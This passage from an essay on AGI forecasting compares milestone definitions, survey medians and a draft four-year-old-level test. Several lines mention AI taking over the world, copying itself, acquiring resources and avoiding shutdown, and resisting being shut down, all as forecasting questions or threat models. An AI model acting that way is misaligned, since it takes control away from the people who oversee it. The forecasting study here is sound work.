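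Passing all four parts might also mean less than it seems to. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous* points out that someone could train a model such as GPT-5 further on exactly these tasks. The model would count as unified, because the same network would do all of them and could talk about what it was doing, but it might not be any better at anything else.

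### How a forecast moves later while models improve

The median is the date by which forecasters think success is as likely as not. It moved much closer after 2022 and at one point was as early as 18 October 2025, but that day passed with the question still open.

| Date of forecast | Median | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | More than five years |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
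| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |

Between the last two forecasts, nine months passed and the median moved ten months later. Success was about two years away both times.

This can happen without any bad news about AI. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus users gave success a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, a 50% chance by 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. Suppose a forecaster with those odds reaches 9 January, nobody has succeeded and she has learned nothing else. She can rule out the dates that held the first 25% of her probability, so her new median is the date that splits the remaining 75% in half. That date was the 62.5% point of her old forecast (25% + 37.5%), which falls between April 2027 and June 2030, probably in 2028. The passage of time alone could therefore explain a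 median of August 2028.

Models also improved a great deal in those months, which should have brought the date forward. Forecasters may have become less confident that anyone would run the tests or agree on the result. A stricter Metaculus question, which among other things requires a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions, gives some support to this explanation, because forecasters there do not seem to have become more pessimistic about AI in general. Its median moved from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki, and was October 2032 in July. The passage of time without success also had less effect on this median, since few people had expected success by 2026.

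### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities whose test scores tend to rise and fall together from person to person. They give each of ten areas a maximum of 10 points.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
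| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The definition lists tasks but doesn't fix a set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. That makes it harder for a company to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is too old to describe the models of late 2026.

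Adam Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

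They argue that much of what looks like poor reasoning is poor vision. On a well-known test of completing grids of patterns, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received a description in words instead of the picture. BabyVision scores have risen rapidly since then, roughly as one would expect if ordinary engineering can fix poor vision. Khoja later said that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

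Memory is harder to forecast because both models scored zero for storing memories, which leaves no trend to extend. Khoja's date therefore depends on his judgement that a breakthrough is close, and he could easily be wrong by several years. *Continual Learning* argues that the absence of memory makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive.

The tests were also made for people, so they may not measure the same abilities in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises this objection and adds that the definition leaves unclear whether a model qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

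The total score can also hide serious weaknesses, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system could score 90% and be unable to remember what happened yesterday. Childlike vision counts for even less of the score than memory does. Mazes, mental rotation and paper folding come under visual reasoning and spatial scanning, which are together worth 3 points. A model could fail all of these tasks, get full marks elsewhere and score 97%, well above Khoja's threshold.

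### Better than most professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

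The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' forecasts imply that the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The often-quoted date of 2050 is when the chance reaches 50% if AGI arrives this century, which leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

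The forecasters also may not all have been predicting the same event. A footnote describes AGI as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best lawyer in the world is much harder than beating one at the 90th percentile. The panel may be too cautious as well. Its median forecasts for the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, but METR reported a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

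The biggest problem with this threshold as a warning is that AI could transform the world before reaching it. In the same survey, experts gave an average 24% chance that AI would be comparable by 2040 to the greatest technologies of a millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of something at least as important as agriculture. Their forecasts imply only about a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) of agreed AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second combines two medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

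### AI systems that could survive without people

At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, as a milestone she hoped would be harder to water down than AGI. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after the sudden death of every person on Earth.

The systems would have to keep the power on and repair the buildings that hold their chips. To keep growing, they would also need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new power stations. Eventually they would run short of some material and have to invent a substitute. AI systems of early 2026 clearly could not do this. Cotra thought AI systems might be able to within five years, and more likely than not would be able to within ten.

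The milestone depends on what companies have built as well as what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station, but if people still run every station, it would have no robots in place to take over if those people died. Cotra sees this dependence as an advantage because it exposes real disagreements about the future, such as whether chip makers and AI companies will automate their own work within about two years of when that becomes possible, as she expects.

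Nobody can run the test, so people would have to judge whether AI was self-sufficient by studying factories and supply chains. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common and it is unclear whether the few remaining human workers are essential. She chose the milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she thinks AI could take over the world while still relying on people for physical work, so the absence of a self-sufficient AI population would not show that the world was safe.

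### Growth in world output

The growth test has the clearest rule of the five, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. Suppose AI raises world growth from 3% to 6% in one year, then to 9%, 12% and just over 15%. Growth meets the test in the fourth year, by the end of which the economy is about 49% larger than at the start (1.06 × 1.09 × 1.12 × 1.15 ≈ 1.49). Statisticians then need some months to add up the year's output. Forecasters who define transformative AI by 15% growth cannot use the test as an early sign, because it measures the event they are trying to predict.

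The test could also miss the change altogether, as it would have missed the industrial revolution, and AI could cause a catastrophe before growth reached 15%.

Forecasts can vary even when the rule is clear. Hadshar reports that experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of 15% growth by 2100 at 19%, while those who answered the same question in the follow-up survey put it at 10%. Far more experts answered the second time, which may explain some of the difference.

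A company's profits might be an earlier signal. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered treating an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

### Where a child's abilities fit

Judging by the latest BabyVision results, AI may already have reached child level on a set of puzzles. In the table, "child-level" means a child's general competence, which is a much harder threshold to reach.

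| Threshold | When child-level competence would probably come | Could a system meet the threshold and fail a child's tests? |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Later | Yes, easily |
| *A Definition of AGI*, above 95% | Unclear | Yes, including tests of vision |
| *A Definition of AGI*, 100% | Earlier, apart from physical skills | Mainly tests of movement and touch |
| Expert panel's AGI | Unclear | Yes, especially physical tests |
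| Self-sufficient AI population | Earlier | Yes, especially tests of understanding people |
| 15% growth | Unclear | Yes, if software drives the growth |

The four Metaculus tasks require little of what a young child does well. The models available in January could do SAT mathematics, but most scored below three-year-olds on BabyVision-Mini. A machine with exactly the abilities of a four-year-old would fail the Metaculus test because it would fail the SAT.

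An AI with a perfect score on *A Definition of AGI* would have most of a child's mental abilities, since it would have to solve mazes, remember recent events and reason about what other people know. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out movement and touch, so a robot controlled by that AI could still be unable to tie a shoelace.

It is harder to guess whether AI would reach the expert panel's threshold before or after it could see and reason like a young child. An AI could outperform nearly every accountant and lawyer without a body, and it could analyse many pictures by writing programs instead of seeing them as a child does. Someone who accepts both the panel's median of 2050 and Brooks's forecasts would expect the professional-level AI first, because Brooks expects that no robot will have a six-year-old's understanding of people by then.

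Growth could come before or after child-level competence. If AI can speed up research and office work enough without a child's flexible learning, as Demski's argument implies, growth could reach the threshold while robots are still bad at clearing a table. If that learning is necessary, child-level AI would come first and might give several years' warning.

A self-sufficient population of AI systems would probably need much of a child's physical competence, because repairing a flooded mine means handling objects in positions nobody planned for. They might avoid some of this by building factories where every part is always in the same place. Because no people would be left to help, they could also do without an eight-year-old's ability to tell when a stranger needs a hint.

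## How to write a milestone that opposed forecasters accept in advance

Forecasters dispute thresholds partly because the wording is too vague, as with Metaculus's silver-medal Turing test, and partly because nobody has arranged to run the tests. Two people who disagree about transformative AI can avoid some of these disputes by writing their own milestone. They should also record, before anyone knows the result, what each of them would conclude from it.

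### Proxies and flukes

In 2023 Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, tried to work out what makes a milestone useful. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, he set four requirements:

- People can easily tell whether a system has met it.
- Meeting it indicates a real effect on the economy and society.
- It measures what people want to know, rather than a proxy that is easier to score.
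- It has no degenerate solution, meaning one that fits the wording but misses the point.

Chess was once a proxy for reasoning, and the bar exam is a proxy for practising law. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but Newman thought it lacked the memory and factual reliability that a working lawyer needs. The exam also gives candidates all the facts they need about each case, which a real client may not do. Newman thinks this explains why AI has often beaten expectations on well-defined problems and fallen short of them on driving. Children's puzzles are proxies too, so Brooks's distinction between performance and competence applies to them.

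The standard example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations that a program called Racter wrote in 1984. The book would have met a milestone such as "an AI publishes a work of fiction", but people were interested in it only because a computer had written it. Newman would therefore exclude any result that people value only because a machine produced it. He also distrusts a first success, which may be luck, and would wait for several successes in different fields.

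Newman then wrote some milestones himself and found fault with nearly all of them. For example, he considered measuring the share of open requests for improvements to public software projects that an AI could handle. But once AI can handle a certain kind of request, people will use it to clear them, so the requests still open will be the ones it can't do, and the score will stay near zero however good AI becomes. Measuring the share of *completed* requests that AI had handled alone would avoid this problem, but it would show progress only after the fact and couldn't test a particular new model.

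By his own account, only two of his milestones seem to meet all four requirements: acing the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for students, and walking into a random house and doing the laundry. The Putnam is a surprising choice, since a contest with known answers is as much a proxy as the bar exam. The laundry milestone is much better. The robot's developers must not have seen the house, the robot has to succeed in several houses, and it gets only the help a house-sitter would, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are.

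### What the wording decides

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) also has a laundry milestone, one of 32 tasks the research group wrote for a survey of AI researchers. The task is to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee. A machine bolted to a table might meet this standard without ever entering a house. A capable but slow household robot would fail it, so the two milestones could easily be met years apart.

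The task closest to a young child's abilities is recognising an object after one example. The system sees a single labelled image of something new, such as a platypus, and must then recognise it in real scenes as well as a typical person can. It may train on labelled images of other things. This wording was reasonable in 2016 but has since become hard to apply. A model trained on much of the internet was probably trained on many pictures of platypuses, so testers would have to invent an animal. The wording also leaves unclear whether the system may see unlabelled pictures of the new object, and how testers should measure typical human performance.

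The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can rarely tell what a laboratory could have done, so a researcher who scored the forecasts in February 2023 counted only tasks that AI systems had publicly achieved. He judged that they had achieved 10 of the 32, close to the roughly nine that the experts had expected, but he thought the right number could be anywhere from seven to 15.

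He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it does not (0.7²). Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected all the tasks to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected them to take correspondingly less time.

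The experts were therefore about right on the overall pace, but less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Of the eight tasks they had given at least a 50% chance by then, half had happened, compared with a quarter of the rest. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The researcher's method may understate the experts' skill, because it counted any forecast between 10% and 50% as 10%.

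After readers objected to some of his judgements, the researcher reversed two of them, and the experts' score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21. Their advantage over saying 50% every time had shrunk by a third, although no forecast had changed. These are the two he reversed and one that he kept:

- **StarCraft II.** The AI had to beat "the best human players" of this video game at least half the time. A program had beaten professionals but had not clearly surpassed the very best player. The researcher first counted this as a success and then as a failure.
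- **Explaining moves.** The AI had to explain a machine's choices in any game that machines play well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". ChatGPT explained its own moves in Scrabble. When the researcher asked it to imagine watching another program play *Montezuma's Revenge*, it gave a clear account of what that program was doing and why. He changed his verdict to a success.
- **Writing a sorting program.** The task says the system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's Codex could write such a program, but it had learned from public code, which contains many of them. A reader thought this disqualified it. The researcher thought "given" referred only to what the system receives after training, and counted it as a success.

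ChatGPT had not watched the other program play, so it could not have known why that program made its moves. It still met the milestone's wording, which required only that an explanation feel complete. This is a degenerate solution, much like Racter's book.

How a question is asked also affects the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. That is a gap of 69 years, compared with 77 years in the 2016 survey. On the tasks question, researchers who were asked to name the year with a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average, while the 50% point was 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Forecasters who want to compare their views should therefore answer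 in the same form.

Forecasts for even a well-worded milestone will change, and they should, because forecasters ought to respond to news. In 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. When Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked the same question in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the date was 2034. They suggest that advances in language models may explain the change. Newman would object to the milestone itself, since a book by a machine could sell well because people are curious about it, as they were about Racter's.

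### Questions that would move both camps

A clear milestone is of little use if reaching it would change neither side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute published two studies in 2024 on how to find questions whose answers would change people's minds. Both were about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, rather than about transformative AI.

In the first, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk. They turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then rated each question by its value of information.

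McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.025). The interview questions were more often about actual harm from AI, and the popular ones about the speed of AI progress. The method is expensive. The comparison also used only superforecasters who were sceptical of the risk, so it does not show that the questions would help opposed camps agree.

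Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that directly in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The participants debated online for eight weeks and met in pairs for video calls, mostly with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The organisers and participants proposed about 250 questions, most of them to be resolved by 2030. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

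| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 | 2% | 43% |

All figures are medians. Three of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates said they did so because of recent policy responses to AI, rather than anything the sceptics had argued. The two camps could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

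One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

Many questions about abilities did worse. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, against the worried group's 10%, but the median member of each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe much whether or not it happened. Both groups already expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century, and they disagreed about when it would do so and what would follow. A child-level milestone is also about an ability, so it could fail in the same way. It has a better chance with people who disagree about when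 transformative AI will arrive, because a new ability is more relevant to that question than to whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Opponents may also imagine different events when they read the same words. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried forecaster might picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic expects a harmless case that only technically counts. Each then estimates how much the event they imagined would change their mind. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* adds that people may build their views from such different ideas that neither would think to ask the other's questions.

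For each camp, one of the most informative questions was whether people they respected would change their minds. A forecaster may have good reason to follow her peers, since they may know something she doesn't, but a milestone has to provide evidence that doesn't depend on who has already been convinced.

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened four of their most informative questions to the public on Metaculus. Rosenberg's peer-reviewed article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) revisited the limits of such collaborations. The most important follow-up must wait until questions resolve in 2030, so for now the results show only how far people say they would change their forecasts.

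### Two forecasters and one milestone

Suppose forecaster A gives transformative AI a 60% chance by 2040 and forecaster B gives it 10%. They agree on a milestone with a deadline in 2030. Both give the milestone a 90% chance if transformative AI is coming by 2040. If it is not, A gives the milestone a 60% chance, because she expects AI to progress quickly anyway, and B gives it 20%.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
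| Transformative AI by 2040 | 60% | 10% |
| Milestone, if transformative AI is coming | 90% | 90% |
| Milestone, if it is not | 60% | 20% |
| Milestone, overall | 78% | 27% |
| Transformative AI, if the milestone occurs | 69% | 33% |
| Transformative AI, if it does not | 27% | 1% |

A's overall figure of 78% is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%. The last two rows follow from Bayes' rule.

A and B disagree about what the milestone would mean, with A assigning it a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and B assigning it 4.5. They can still agree to use it because each has stated in advance how far success and failure would move them. Success would mainly move B, who did not expect it, and failure would mainly move A. Both risk having to change their minds a great deal, so the milestone is a fair one to offer an opponent.

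The gap between A's and B's estimates starts at 50 percentage points and falls to 36 if the milestone occurs or 26 if it does not. But percentage points can mislead when one estimate is close to zero. A's odds start at 13.5 times B's, then fall to 4.5 times if the milestone occurs or rise to 27 times if it does not. If the milestone does not occur, A comes much closer to B's view that transformative AI is unlikely, but they disagree more than before about how unlikely it is. That disagreement could matter a lot if they were pricing insurance against it.

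A more dramatic milestone could easily be less useful. Suppose both forecasters give a spectacular feat a 10% chance if transformative AI is coming and a 1% chance if it is not. If the feat happened, A's probability that transformative AI is coming would rise to 94% and B's to 53%. But overall, A gives the feat only a 6% chance and B gives it 2%, so it very probably would not happen. If it didn't, A would be at 58% and B at 9%, almost where they started.

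The first milestone would close between a third and two fifths of the gap on average, depending on whose probabilities one uses. Rosenberg and colleagues' question closed about 5%. Real opponents will probably find it much harder to write a milestone that moves both of them this far, partly because their numbers will be less convenient.

### A draft for a four-year-old's abilities

The draft below shows how A and B might word a milestone for an AI that sees and reasons like a young child. It uses four-year-olds because they can follow instructions and because by that age children outperform apes on physical problems as well as social ones.

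| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Age | Children who have turned four but not five |
| Abilities | Recognise an invented object after one picture; predict what hidden, stacked or falling objects will do; predict what someone with a false belief will do; learn a simple game from three demonstrations |
| Tasks | 400 new tasks, 100 for each ability, which testers write after the system's makers have stopped changing it |
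| Tools | No internet, no human help, and no writing or running of programs |
| Training | No limits before the makers stop; afterwards only the examples and practice that a child gets |
| Children | At least 400, from three or more countries, who each try 20 tasks |
| Pass mark | In every ability, at most eight percentage points below the children's average |
| Judges | One chosen by A, one by B, and a developmental psychologist whom both accept; the majority decides |
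| Deadline | 31 December 2029 |

The children and the system see the same scenes on a screen and answer aloud or by choosing a picture. The recognition tasks avoid the platypus problem by using creatures that the testers invented. For example, a child or a system might see a drawing of one and then have to find a stuffed toy version half hidden in a crowded room.

Each year the testers run the test on the leading models on sale, so the result doesn't depend on a company choosing to enter. If nobody runs the test before the deadline, the milestone is void, so that B can't claim victory just because the money ran out.

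The eight-point allowance accounts for chance variation in scores. A system that can solve 80% of all such tasks will usually score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100, because the standard error is four points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100). Without the allowance, a system exactly as good as the children's average would pass each part about half the time, and all four parts only about 6% of the time. With the allowance, it would pass all four about 91% of the time. A system that was really eight points worse in every ability would have only a 6% chance of passing all four.

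### Objections and repairs

People who think a child's abilities would be the decisive sign may object that the draft tests the wrong thing. Benson-Tilsen argued that most of what four-year-olds do is hard because it is not a task, and this draft contains 400 tasks. A and B can partly fix this by spreading the test over a week. On Monday, the children and the system watch someone play with 30 invented objects, a few of which always stop rolling when a light goes off, though nobody points this out. On Friday, the testers ask a question that only someone who had noticed this could answer. The system would have to form a useful idea without being told to and then remember it for four days. This still wouldn't show how it had formed the idea, which is what Benson-Tilsen cares about most.

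Brooks would expect companies to train on the four published kinds of task, so testers could add two more abilities and keep them secret. They would give the judges a sealed description of these before the makers stop changing their systems. A and B would have to trust the judges' assessment that the secret tasks were fair. Brooks would also want people to spend time with the machine. The judges could do this and publish their impressions, as long as those impressions did not change the result.

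If a system passes the test and little changes as a result, believers might say that it never had a child's general competence. So they should write down beforehand what else such a system should be able to do within two years, such as guiding a robot through a house it has never seen. That record would show whether they had misjudged the test or changed their criteria afterward.

Someone who agrees with Demski that a child's abilities could come after the transformation would learn little if every system failed. Changing the child test can't fix this, so it needs to be paired with a second milestone, such as outside evaluators finding by the same deadline that AI has doubled the pace of AI research for a full year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to use clusters of questions in this way, as early signs of which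 imagined future is coming. Demski's account would look more plausible if AI research doubled in pace while every system failed the child test, and Benson-Tilsen's would look more plausible if a system passed the child test first.

Others doubt that a child's abilities are *enough*, and the draft does little to address that doubt. A system could learn a game from three demonstrations and never progress to adult work. It might also be too expensive to use, so the testers should publish what each answer cost. The test also doesn't show that a machine could clear a table, because the system being tested has no body. A and B should call the milestone "sees and reasons like a four-year-old on a screen", and add something like Newman's laundry test if they care about robots.

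The public will probably argue about the result whatever the rules say, as Yudkowsky would predict, but the rules need to bind only A and B. The greater danger is that A and B have imagined different events, as the opposing forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study may have done. Before signing, they could each decide separately whether a dozen invented results meet the milestone. For example, a system might pass in English but fail in Spanish, or pass easily on three abilities and miss the fourth by one point. A company might also admit later that its model was secretly running a program to analyse the pictures. They should rewrite the rules wherever their decisions differ.

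Kapoor and Narayanan expect any large change to be gradual, so A and B should record their estimates for 2060 as well as 2040.

Most of these repairs make the milestone harder to reach, so A and B must re-estimate its chances. Suppose both now give the milestone an 80% chance if transformative AI is coming. If transformative AI is not coming, A gives the milestone a 40% chance instead of 60%, and B gives it 10% instead of 20%. After a success, A would put the chance that transformative AI is coming at 75% and B would put it at 47%, a gap of 28 points instead of 36. After a failure, they would put it at 33% and 2%, a gap of 31 points instead of 26. The stricter test brings them closer if a system passes but leaves them further apart if none does, because A can more easily believe that transformative AI is coming and the test was too hard.
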